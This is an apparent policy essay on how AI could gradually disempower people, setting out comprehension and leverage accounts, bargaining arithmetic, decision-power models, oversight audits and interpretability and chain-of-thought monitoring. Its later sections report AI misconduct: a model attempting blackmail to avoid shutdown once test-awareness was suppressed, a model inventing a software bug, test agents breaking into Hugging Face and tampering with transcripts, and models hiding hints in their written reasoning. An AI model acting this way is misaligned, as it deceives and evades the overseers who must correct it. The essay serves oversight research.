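# Policies against human disempowerment by AI: protecting understanding or protecting bargaining power

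## The two accounts and the policies each implies

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human work and judgement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the concept as a contrast to the scenarios that had dominated discussion of AI risk, in which a powerful system abruptly seizes control. In its scenario, firms, governments and individuals adopt AI because it does some job better or more cheaply than a person would, and together those choices leave people unable to direct the institutions they live under, even if no AI system rebels.

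Two broad explanations of how AI could disempower people point to different policies. On the comprehension account, people lose influence because they can no longer understand, predict or correct the systems that govern their lives. Someone who accepts this account will want AI systems that people can inspect and public bodies that give reasons for their decisions. On the leverage account, people lose influence because powerful actors no longer need their work, taxes, consent or obedience. This explanation favors policies that let people keep work that matters, hold shares in AI companies, or have rights that do not depend on their usefulness. The two labels are used for ease of analysis, and most authors on the subject combine both explanations.

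### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the fact that economies, states and cultures satisfy human wants fairly well, though never completely. They attribute this to two mechanisms. The explicit one is that people vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. The implicit one is dependence, since none of these systems has ever been able to run without human labour and thought. They believe that the implicit mechanism contributes more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

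The economy is the simplest case, because people are both its workers and its customers. Wages have made up roughly 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending, which is about 70% of US GDP, steers what firms produce. States also depend on people. A government funded by taxes has a reason to want educated and productive citizens. Soldiers and police officers come from the population and can refuse orders, so even a dictatorship has to keep some part of the population content. Ideas, too, have so far survived and spread only through people, which limits how much damage a harmful ideology can do before the community that holds it fails.

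AI could remove the dependence in all of these places, which would also weaken the explicit mechanism. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers with machines. Consumers without wages have less to spend, and voters have less influence over a government whose revenue comes from taxes on AI profits. Competition also encourages firms and countries to replace people, because those that insist on human involvement risk losing to those that do not.

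Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the labour market stops paying people, the state can't repair the damage simply by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, because this shifts the burden onto the state without lifting it. Citizens would depend on the government for their living just when it had stopped depending on them for revenue, so it would gain economic leverage over them.

They also distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks, and the prosperity can hide the shift. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The argument is a chain of conditional claims based more on historical analogy than on measurement, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the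 process.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on the incentives that advanced AI would create, gives the clearest statement of the leverage account. Drago and Laine argue that powerful actors (states, corporations and large bureaucracies) look after ordinary people because people yield a return, through taxes or profits, and can endanger an actor's hold on power, through votes or a credible threat of revolt, rather than out of goodwill. When AI supplies the return instead, powerful actors lose their incentive to invest in people, which Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse.

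They apply the claim even to teachers. Public schools exist partly because educated workers make a state richer, so a state that earns its money from AI has less reason to pay for them, even though parents may well still want humans to teach their children.

The term "intelligence curse" echoes the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. Drago and Laine treat oil states as a preview of AI's effects, but the evidence they cite is more mixed than the label suggests. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both drew a little over $8,000 per person in resource rents between 1995 and 2014 and had each been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in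 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, which had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, has a sovereign wealth fund worth over $300,000 per citizen.

Oil states' financial independence from their people did not determine how those people fared. Eibl and Hertog attribute some autocrats' generosity to credible threats of revolt, and in Norway strong institutions already constrained the government. Drago and Laine think both protections are less likely to help with AI, because few states have institutions like Norway's and a regime that makes concessions under threat can withdraw them later. AI surveillance and autonomous drones may also remove the threat altogether. They expect AI to be a worse curse than oil, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a long-term reason to diversify, and an oil state still needs human soldiers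 and clerks. But that need for people also makes oil states weaker evidence about AI, since none of them has tested what happens when a government needs almost nobody.

### Leverage as a bargaining position

Leverage is what the other side loses if a person or group withholds cooperation. Drago and Laine describe it in words, with the example of Silicon Valley engineers whose scarce skills won them high salaries, free meals and a laundry service. A standard formula from bargaining theory makes the idea exact. Suppose that a worker and a firm can produce something together and have to agree on how to divide it. Each has a fallback, which is what that party gets if they reach no agreement. If they split evenly whatever the agreement adds, then:

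pay = own fallback + ½ × (joint output − both fallbacks)

Suppose a worker and a firm can produce 100 together. Without an agreement, the worker would earn 20, perhaps from odd jobs, and the firm would make 30. Agreement therefore adds 100 − 20 − 30 = 50. If they split this gain equally, the worker gets 20 + 25 = 45 and the firm gets 30 + 25 = 55. The worker's leverage is the 25 the firm would lose if the worker refused.

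Now suppose the firm acquires an AI system that can do most of the job, which raises its fallback to 75. The worker is as skilled and diligent as before, and joint output is still 100, but the gain from agreement is now only 5. Pay falls to 22.5, and a refusal costs the firm 2.5. Once the firm's fallback reaches 80, the gain is zero, and above 80 the firm has no reason to make an offer.

This result depends on the gap between what the firm can do with the worker and what it can do without. If the AI system also makes the worker more productive, so that joint output rises to 145 while the firm's fallback rises to 75, pay stays at 45 and a refusal still costs the firm 25. In the original case, if a public income raises the worker's fallback from 20 to 40, pay rises to 55, but a refusal costs the firm only 15 instead of 25. A policy that promises to "empower" people by paying them can therefore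 raise their income while reducing their leverage.

The formula assumes an even split and a single worker, but firms usually bargain with many workers, whose joint refusal may cost far more than the sum of single refusals. It also assumes that both sides know the numbers. A worker who wrongly believes that the firm could make 75 alone may settle for 22.5 when they could have got 45, so ignorance can waste leverage. For states, the formula is only a guide because obedience and consent have no price, but the same reasoning applies. Tax revenue from AI companies and a machine police force are fallbacks for a government, and they make its citizens' cooperation worth less to it.

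### The comprehension account

No single text sets out the comprehension account as fully as *The Intelligence Curse* sets out its rival. An early source is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Its first half describes a gradual process in which machine learning increases people's ability to "get what we can measure" and society drifts away from whatever they cannot measure. Christiano doubted that an AI catastrophe would look like a malicious machine taking its makers by surprise.

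In the discussion beneath the essay, Christiano explained the role of understanding. He imagined developers training AI systems to act so that people would rate videos of the results as acceptable. Such systems might really avoid killing anyone, but the videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong, and noticing the problem would require understanding "complicated facts about the situation that are beyond human comprehension". Carl Shulman, who also writes on AI risk, objected that this account hides the end state, in which AI systems control the means of force. He thought the intermediate state was unstable, because people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to fix the remaining faults, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano accepted that a takeover by force might follow within about a year, but he thought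 the important moment came earlier, while people could still have acted. In effect, they disagreed about which of the two accounts describes the decisive step.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher applies the comprehension account to politics. He uses "algocracy" to mean a situation in which algorithmic systems structure and limit people's chances to take part in and understand public decisions. He distinguishes the complaint that such systems are hidden, which a government could fix by publishing what it keeps secret, from the complaint that they are opaque. A system is opaque if people may be unable to understand it even when nothing is secret. Danaher argues that opacity threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. He considers both resisting and accommodating algorithmic rule, but doubts that either would succeed without endangering other things people value.

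*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public. If Danaher is right, a government has to make an opaque system comprehensible or stop using it. On the reply's account, it might instead keep the system and protect those rights by other means.

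Kulveit and colleagues give the most concrete examples of how people could lose understanding, although their main argument concerns dependence. Financial markets could become too fast and complex for people to regulate or make informed decisions in. AI systems that draft and interpret legislation might produce rules that citizens cannot navigate without AI assistance. A parliament can question a human official, but an AI system used in public administration may be too complex to review meaningfully, and any review may rely on more AI.

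For choosing policies, comprehension is the ability to predict what a system will do, explain why it did it, detect when it has gone wrong, and correct the error. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, an AI system might decide who receives a disability benefit. An applicant may be able to predict a refusal, because everyone with her diagnosis gets one, without knowing why. She may get a letter explaining the refusal but not learn from it that the system misread her medical file. Or she may find the mistake but be unable to get it corrected, because no one in the office can change the result. Correction fits only partly within comprehension, because it requires both knowledge of what would fix the error and the authority to make the change, which belongs to leverage.

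It matters whose understanding a policy improves. The applicant needs to know enough to contest her own case, the official who runs the scheme needs to see patterns across thousands of cases, and the experts who audit the system need to know how it arrives at its outputs. Improving one group's understanding does not necessarily improve the others'. Researchers might understand a model thoroughly while the minister approves whatever it recommends and applicants learn nothing. Danaher is worried about the public's understanding, so better tools for specialists would address his concern only indirectly, through trust in the specialists. Christiano's worry is more severe, because even the experts would be unable to understand the facts he has in mind.

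### Sorting policies by the loss they address

Authors are hard to sort into the two camps. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that people could not take back the work they had delegated to some 100 billion AI "employees", because they would have no other options and the system could clearly stop them. Both reasons would apply even if people understood everything. Drago and Laine's proposals include interpretability, research that explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. They want it because fewer AI catastrophes would give governments less reason to centralise control of the technology. Kulveit and colleagues' proposed remedies include requiring that people be able to understand AI outputs, taxing AI revenue and limiting AI ownership of assets. They expect such restrictions to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a restriction gives up, the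 stronger the incentive to get round it.

Policies are easier to sort between the two accounts than authors are. A policy can be sorted by asking whether it would still help in each of two extreme worlds. In the first, people understand everything but nobody with power needs them, so a measure that helps there makes up for lost bargaining power. In the second, the economy and the state cannot run without people, but people understand nothing about how either works, so a measure that helps there makes up for lost understanding.

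The table applies the test to six kinds of measure, four of which need a definition. An explanation duty is a legal obligation to give an affected person or an overseer the reasons for a decision. An ownership stake is a claim on the income of AI capital, with or without a vote on how its managers use it. A veto point is a step at which a named human or human body can stop a decision from taking effect. An unconditional right is a legal claim that a person keeps whether or not anyone gains from their work.

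| Measure | People understand everything, but nobody needs them | People are indispensable, but understand nothing | Loss it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | No, they already understand | Yes, for those who can use the findings | Comprehension |
| Explanation duties | Hardly, unless the reasons support an appeal | Yes, if the reasons are true and clear | Comprehension |
| Required human work | Yes, while the requirement holds | Hardly, they already have leverage | Leverage |
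| Ownership stakes | Yes, as income, and as a say if the stake carries votes | Partly: the income helps, the votes are blind | Leverage |
| Veto points | Yes, if the veto binds | Hardly, nobody knows when to refuse | Leverage, but useless without comprehension |
| Unconditional rights | Yes, if someone enforces them | Partly: people may not notice a breach | Leverage, by making it matter less |

Vetoes belong with the policies that protect leverage, but they also depend on comprehension. A person with a veto who understands nothing can only refuse at random or approve everything, and approval without the time, knowledge or authority to refuse is rubber-stamping. Unconditional rights are meant to let people live decently without leverage, and they do nothing to restore it.

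Every measure in the column about people whom nobody needs, whether required work, ownership, vetoes or rights, depends on someone with the power to uphold it, and in that world the powerful gain nothing by doing so. They might do it out of habit, conviction or respect for the law, and strong institutions have restrained governments before, as in Norway. But anyone who proposes such a measure to protect people's leverage should explain why it would last. And since the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues involves both losses at once, a measure that helps in only one of the imagined worlds will probably need to be combined with one from the other list.

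### The objection that people would resist

All of this assumes that people would lose influence without much resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this implausible. He examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both scenarios rely on feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process. He also argues that both treat the public as onlookers and assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere.

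Jedlička has historical counterexamples. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 with demands for rules on AI. The workers AI now displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the weavers were. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to diverge, because their labour protections, political systems and industries differ. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which merely anticipating transformative AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect the technology's development, deployment or governance. A prediction of disempowerment could provoke such a reaction and so prove false.

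He concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that a failed revolt can entrench the order it attacked. He even allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and he leaves open under what conditions any of his mechanisms would be decisive.

The texts Jedlička criticises, and the leverage account generally, offer several replies to him. Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss resistance, suggesting that a state with advanced AI could predict and shut down unrest before it put pressure on anyone. Jedlička fairly treats this as an assumption, since the capability does not yet exist. They also discuss the checks that societal systems place on one another, and argue that the same connections can spread the damage. The charge that they ignore stabilising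 forces is therefore somewhat too strong. Divergence between countries may not help much either. If some countries give up the economic gains from AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least influence.

The more important reply is that resistance itself depends on leverage. A strike works by imposing a loss on the employer, and in the bargaining example AI cuts that loss from 25 to 2.5. The same holds for tax revolts and for soldiers who refuse to fire. Jedlička's historical cases all come from times when employers and states still needed large numbers of people, so they show that people resist, but not that resistance would keep working once that need is gone.

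His critique weakens the gradual scenario more as a forecast of smooth, worldwide decline than as a warning about where incentives lead if nobody intervenes, and Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible. For policy, the dispute mostly affects timing. Organised pressure has its best chance while the other side still has much to lose by refusing, so it is better to fight early for measures that powerful actors would not grant unprompted, such as binding vetoes or rights to a share of AI income.

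## Finding out which kind of influence is being lost

Early action helps only if it addresses the loss that is under way. To identify that loss, a policymaker has to look at a particular decision, such as the award of disability benefits, and a particular group, such as the officials who sign off the awards. The policymaker can then ask whether those officials would notice if the AI system got a case wrong, and whether the result would change if they objected. If they would miss the error, they have a comprehension problem, which better information or training might fix. If they would see the error but have to let it through, they have a leverage problem, because they lack the authority to change the result, and a clearer explanation of the system will not give it to them. The policymaker has to ask the same questions separately about people applying for the benefits.

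### The RAND model of decision-making power

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, tried to make the loss of decision-making power measurable. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research institute. They start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. In that theory, a coalition is decisive for a choice if its members get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power without any one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

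A five-member grants committee that votes by majority shows how such a count works. Any three members can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems take over two of the seats, there are still ten, but only one is all human. If a third seat goes to an AI system, the three systems can decide everything alone, and the two remaining humans need at least one system's vote to pass anything.

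Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the deciding group. They distinguish it from human disenfranchisement, in which automation removes people from decisions. If the committee shrank from five people to three because software handled most of the work, two people would be enough to decide.

Their remaining mechanism is agenda control, in which AI systems choose which options humans see. Suppose a system reads 400 applications and passes ten to an all-human committee. Every minimal coalition on the committee is still human, but the system has already rejected 390 applicants. In an interview for RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux called this the most subtle of the mechanisms because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the same problem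 in military systems that recommend courses of action. Commanders formally keep the decision, but they choose under time pressure from recommendations they can hardly verify. An auditor who counts only the final vote will miss agenda control, so the audit has to count shortlisting as a decision too.

The main formal result describes an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux want governments to monitor how far institutions are from that state, because they think the loss of human influence could become irreversible there. Boudreaux's reasons are that AI systems in control would have to choose to hand power back, that people might no longer have the skills to use it, and that removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

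The number of minimal coalitions in the end state means little without their size and membership. A jury that must be unanimous also has only one, consisting of all twelve jurors, and a country under a human autocrat has only one, consisting of the autocrat. A count of coalitions also can't show that a loss is irreversible, because Boudreaux's reasons for irreversibility concern skills, costs and incentives, which need separate evidence.

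The model also gives the same weight to every member with the same voting power, so a committee member who can't follow the applications, or who would lose her job for voting no, counts as much as an independent expert. The coalition count therefore shows only who formally decides, and a diagnosis also needs indicators of whether those people understand the decision and could safely refuse. Boudreaux said in June 2026 that he and his colleagues were developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

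### Signs that people no longer understand

Many proposed measures of disempowerment only count how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online essay, objects that such counts do not separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. A programmer whose AI system writes all her code may have gained or lost influence over the finished product. The essay suggests checking instead how well people can predict a system's behaviour and whether overseers flag the examples they should.

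An auditor can run a prediction test with few resources. The auditor gives the benefits officials 100 old files with the system's decisions hidden and asks them to predict each one. Their score has to be compared with what they could get by guessing. If the system approved 90 of the 100, anyone who guesses "approved" every time will get 90 right, so the auditor should choose files with about as many refusals as approvals.

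Prediction alone does not show that people could catch a mistake. To test this, the auditor can plant errors, such as a recommendation based on the wrong applicant's income, and count how many the officials find.

In another test, the auditor picks a decision from six months ago, gives the team the records, and asks which facts settled it and what change would have reversed it. The auditor then makes that change and reruns the same version of the system. If the result stays the same, the team's explanation was plausible but wrong. If nobody kept the records or the old version, the team can't properly test its explanation.

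Surveys are easier to run but give weaker evidence. *I started with a workplace question*, a post about a survey of people who use AI at work, reports that daily users showed the strongest signs of dependence, including deference to AI outputs and difficulty doing tasks alone. These are self-reports, and people who already found the tasks difficult may have turned to AI more often. People may also misunderstand a system without realizing it.

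Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation to measure how well the public understands the state. Pages and cross-references are easy to count, but a long law with good guidance may be easier to use than a short, vague one. It would be better to test people on what they are entitled to, once with an AI assistant and once without. If the gap between the two scores widened over the years, people would increasingly need AI to understand the law.

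### Signs that people are no longer needed

The best-known indicator of leverage is labour's share of income. Altiorem's *Modeling Ghost GDP*, a summary in an online library of sustainable-finance research, reports that US labour received 54.1% of nonfarm output in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began its records in 1947. This figure is second-hand, and it is not directly comparable with the rough 60% of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues use, because the two have different bases. It also does not show how much of the fall, if any, AI caused.

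Even an accurate labour share can mislead about leverage. In the earlier bargaining example, when AI made the worker more productive, the worker's share of output fell from 45% to 31%, although the firm stood to lose as much from a refusal to work as before. With a public income, the share rose to 55%, although the firm stood to lose less. The labour share is a useful warning sign, but assessing leverage requires knowing what employers would lose if people stopped working.

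The cost of a strike to an employer measures workers' bargaining power more directly. It is the income the employer loses during a stoppage, minus the wages it saves, once AI has covered whatever work it can. The number of days lost to strikes is a poor substitute, because workers who don't strike may be content or may know that a strike would fail.

Managers could also test how long their organisation would run without its staff by simulating an absence and recording which function fails first and when. They should repeat the exercise with the AI switched off, since Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. If a billing office could run for six weeks without its clerks but only an hour without its software, the clerks would have little leverage and the software supplier would have a lot.

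For citizens, the closest equivalent is the share of tax that comes from workers. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use by the token (the unit of text that a model processes), draws the same parallel with oil states as Drago and Laine. It overstates the case by listing Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty, given how far child mortality fell there. A falling tax share is a warning about a government's incentives but, as Oman illustrates, does not show how it treats its citizens.

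Most of the direct measures do not seem to exist as public statistics:

| Indicator | What it tracks | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, planted errors, reconstruction | Overseers' comprehension | No regular public series appears to exist |
| Complexity of legislation | Public's comprehension | Length is easy to count; tests of whether people can use the law appear to be missing |
| Labour's share of income | Workers' leverage, roughly | US series since 1947; 54.1% in early 2026, according to Altiorem |
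| Workers' share of tax | Citizens' leverage over the state | Analysts can estimate it from published tax receipts |
| Cost of a strike, given available AI | Workers' leverage | Agencies count days lost; nobody appears to publish this cost regularly |
| Time an organisation can run without staff | Workers' leverage | Some employers may estimate it privately; no public series appears to exist |

### Why override rates mislead

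Boudreaux suggests tracking how often humans override AI recommendations. Many systems already log this, but a low rate has at least three possible explanations. The system may be good, the reviewers may be unable to see its mistakes, or they may see the mistakes but lack the power to correct them.

A high override rate is also hard to interpret. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cites a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Whether the other 30% were improvements depends on the judges. The review cites evidence that some judges do better than the algorithm, but also that race was among the factors that predicted departures from its advice in sentencing. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models decision-makers who respond less to an algorithm as it raises more alerts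 or makes more errors. So overrides could also rise because tired staff ignore alerts, even though their knowledge and authority have not changed.

An auditor can separate the three explanations of a low rate by measuring three things:

1. Independent experts decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the AI's answers, which gives the system's error rate.
2. Reviewers privately judge a set of recommendations, some of them with planted errors. No manager sees their answers, so they have no reason to hide their doubts.
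3. The auditor slips similar cases into the ordinary queue and records whether reviewers override them and whether the override stands. The cases are fictitious, so no real applicant suffers.

Here are three imaginary offices, each of which handles 1,000 real cases and overrides 20 of them:

| | Good system | Ignorant reviewers | Powerless reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
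| AI error rate | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Planted errors noticed in private | 90 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Planted errors overridden in the queue | 90 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

In the office with the good system, the AI makes 20 mistakes. The reviewers correct 18 and reject 2 sound recommendations. The ignorant reviewers face 100 mistakes. They override 2 of them and 18 of the 900 sound recommendations, which is no better than chance. The powerless reviewers also face 100 mistakes and notice 90, but correct only 20.

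The private test has to include sound recommendations as well as errors, because a reviewer who objects to everything would find every planted error. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), a paper on systems that explain their recommendations, uses a standard method for this. It compares two rates:

hit rate = errors flagged ÷ all errors

false alarm rate = sound recommendations flagged ÷ all sound recommendations

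The gap between the rates reflects how well reviewers can tell errors from sound recommendations. If both rates are high, the reviewers are merely suspicious. The ignorant reviewers score 2% on both.

Each result points to a different remedy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for effective oversight that fit the two failing offices. Reviewers who cannot recognize errors need training that includes cases known to be wrong, while those who lack the power to correct errors need an assurance that overriding the system will not damage their careers, for instance by slowing down their work. An office may have both problems, and managers may not discover the second until they have fixed the first, since reviewers who never notice an error never find out whether they are allowed to correct it.

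A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out two limits of the check. Planted errors tend to be the kinds people already expect, and an institution may respond slowly even when a reviewer correctly reports a fault. Auditors can reduce the first problem by copying errors from real incidents, and the second by following each objection until someone acts on it. It is harder to get around the need for someone to know the right answer. In the situation that worried Christiano, where the relevant facts are beyond human comprehension, nobody could reliably supply that answer, so the check is least useful where people have lost the most understanding.

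### Measuring AI's share of the economy and of decisions

For society as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, though current statistics are not enough to track either.

*Counting AI*, from the American think tank Brookings, explains why national accounts can't yet isolate AI's contribution. Firms record much of their spending on building AI as running costs rather than investment. If a model improves while its price stays the same, price statistics may miss the improvement. Free AI services and those bundled into other software often leave no separate transaction to count.

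The United States does have surveys of AI use. About 18% of US firms told the Census Bureau in December 2025 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. In a Gallup survey from the last quarter of 2025, nearly 26% of workers said they used AI daily or several times a week. *Counting AI* proposes adding an index built from the usage data that AI providers already collect, converted into a common unit and broken down by industry and region. Separate national accounts for AI would follow later.

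Such an index would show where AI is spreading, which could help policymakers decide where to run the more expensive tests, but it would not show who is losing influence. Even a perfect figure for AI's share of GDP would not show that, because the share could rise while AI made workers more productive and left their bargaining power intact.

The fraction of major decisions made by AI is a more direct measure, but it requires defining a "major" decision and what it means for AI to make one. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI use, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports that 17 of the Social Security Administration's use cases, or 52%, support service delivery and benefits processing. These figures count use cases rather than decisions, so a system that drafts letters and one that sorts thousands of claims would each count once.

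The RAND mechanisms suggest a more workable method. Auditors could sample corporate decisions above a certain sum and record whether any human could have refused, whether an AI system had a vote, and who drew up the options. They should keep these answers separate, because directors who vote on everything but see only options that an AI system selected need a different remedy from directors whom the company no longer consults. A composite score such as the one proposed in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, which would combine several measures of the power of companies and other actors in AI, would be easier to publish but could hide this difference. An average of understanding and leverage, for example, might not change if understanding improved while leverage fell.

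All these measures also need a baseline, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that society has no external reference point. A company can compare its results with its plan, but humanity, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), has no defined seat of authority or explicit objectives, and its goals emerge from culture, markets and competing ideas. If AI changes those as well, people may report that they are satisfied because AI has shaped what they want. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, face a similar problem when they define a gap between what AI can do and what institutions can control. They concede that there is no agreed measure of either, and that a widening gap would not by itself prove that control had become inadequate.

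The RAND end state provides a fixed point of comparison for formal decision-making power, but not for understanding or bargaining power. The best available comparisons for those are an institution's own past and a similar office that uses less AI. Both comparisons become harder as AI spreads. An agency that wants to know in 2030 whether its reviewers have become worse at finding errors should run its first test now, while it still employs people who learned the job without AI.

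## Making AI systems understandable to people

Officials who miss planted errors may need more training, but the system they oversee may also be impossible for anyone to follow. The first policy the comprehension account suggests is to change the system so that people can see how it reaches its outputs. The goal is legibility, meaning how well a given audience can follow a system's workings.

### How interpretability research works

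A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through a series of layers until it can predict the next word. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can see every number, but working out what the numbers mean is much harder. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blog post for lay readers, recounts how researchers first looked for artificial neurons that each stood for one concept, but found that a concept corresponds to a combination of neurons and that each neuron belongs to many combinations.

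Researchers begin by finding these combinations, which they call features. Suppose a model had only three neurons. Researchers could feed it many texts about fraud, average the activations, and subtract the average for other texts. The result might be a direction such as (0.6, 0.8, 0), which they could use to score any new text:

fraud score = 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 + 0 × neuron 3

A text that produces activations of (3, 4, 2) scores 5. One that produces (4, −3, 2) scores 0, although the activations are about as large.

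Next, researchers trace how features combine. They calculate how much a small change to one feature would shift the features in later layers and the answer. They then diagram the strongest effects to show how the model gets from question to answer.

The diagram may still be wrong, because a feature can accompany an answer without contributing to it. Researchers test the diagram by erasing or replacing a feature and running the model again. If the answer changes as the diagram predicts, they have evidence that the model uses the feature.

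### What one method shows an overseer

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took Anthropic's Claude models through all of these steps. They looked for concepts that a model is disposed to put into words, whether or not it does so. Using 1,000 sample texts, they calculated how a small change in the activations at each layer would affect the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later on. Averaging these effects gave one table of numbers per layer, *J*. Mathematicians call such a table of rates of change a Jacobian, so the method is called the Jacobian lens. It scores every word in the model's vocabulary:

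word scores = *W* × normalised (*J* × activations)

*W* is the table the model itself uses to convert its final layer into words. The top-scoring words give an overseer a short, readable list of the concepts active at that moment.

One test used the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but it was on the list in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They repeated the test on 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

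To rule out the possibility that the "spider" pattern simply contained the number 8, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animal took effect in earlier layers of the model than swapping the answer. The model therefore seems to have worked out the animal first and the number of legs afterwards.

The lens is most useful to an overseer when it shows a concept that never reaches the output. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the AI assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens's list included "leverage" and part of the word "blackmail", along with "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs, but it did in 13 of 180 runs when the researchers erased the patterns associated with being tested. The model had behaved well partly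 because it treated the emails as a test, so an auditor who had seen only the ordinary runs would have been too confident. In most of the altered runs, though, it still refused on ethical grounds.

The lens lists concepts without showing how they relate. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared when Opus 4.5 correctly treated fabricated search results as an attack. "Fake" also appeared when Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one. If "fraud" appeared while a model was processing a benefits claim, an official could not tell from the list whether the model suspected the applicant or was making something up itself.

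Some processing also bypasses the concepts that the lens detects. When the researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" inside the model, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Misbehaviour that a model has practised often enough might go undetected in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend the lens for flagging cases for review, but do not claim that it is sufficient for monitoring.

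Other methods have limits too. According to Astral Codex Ten, by 2024–2025 different teams mapping the same model were getting different features, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to unrelated text. The blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the view of Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggled with large models doing long, complex tasks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand models fully towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. Nobody yet knows how to produce a complete explanation of an advanced model, so a regulator cannot demand one.

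### Written reasoning as a cheaper window

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can read this text without access to the model's activations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends that developers invest in monitoring it, but warns that monitoring is imperfect and that the opportunity to do it may be fragile.

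Monitoring of this kind can be valuable. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the system was not running at the time. Henry adds that outside investigators had to rely mainly on what the agents had written, and that the agents had tampered on a small scale with parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts checked.

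The basic weakness is that the model also generates the written steps, and it may have reached its answer another way. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news article, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since argued that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, over half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures, so the low percentages may exaggerate the problem.

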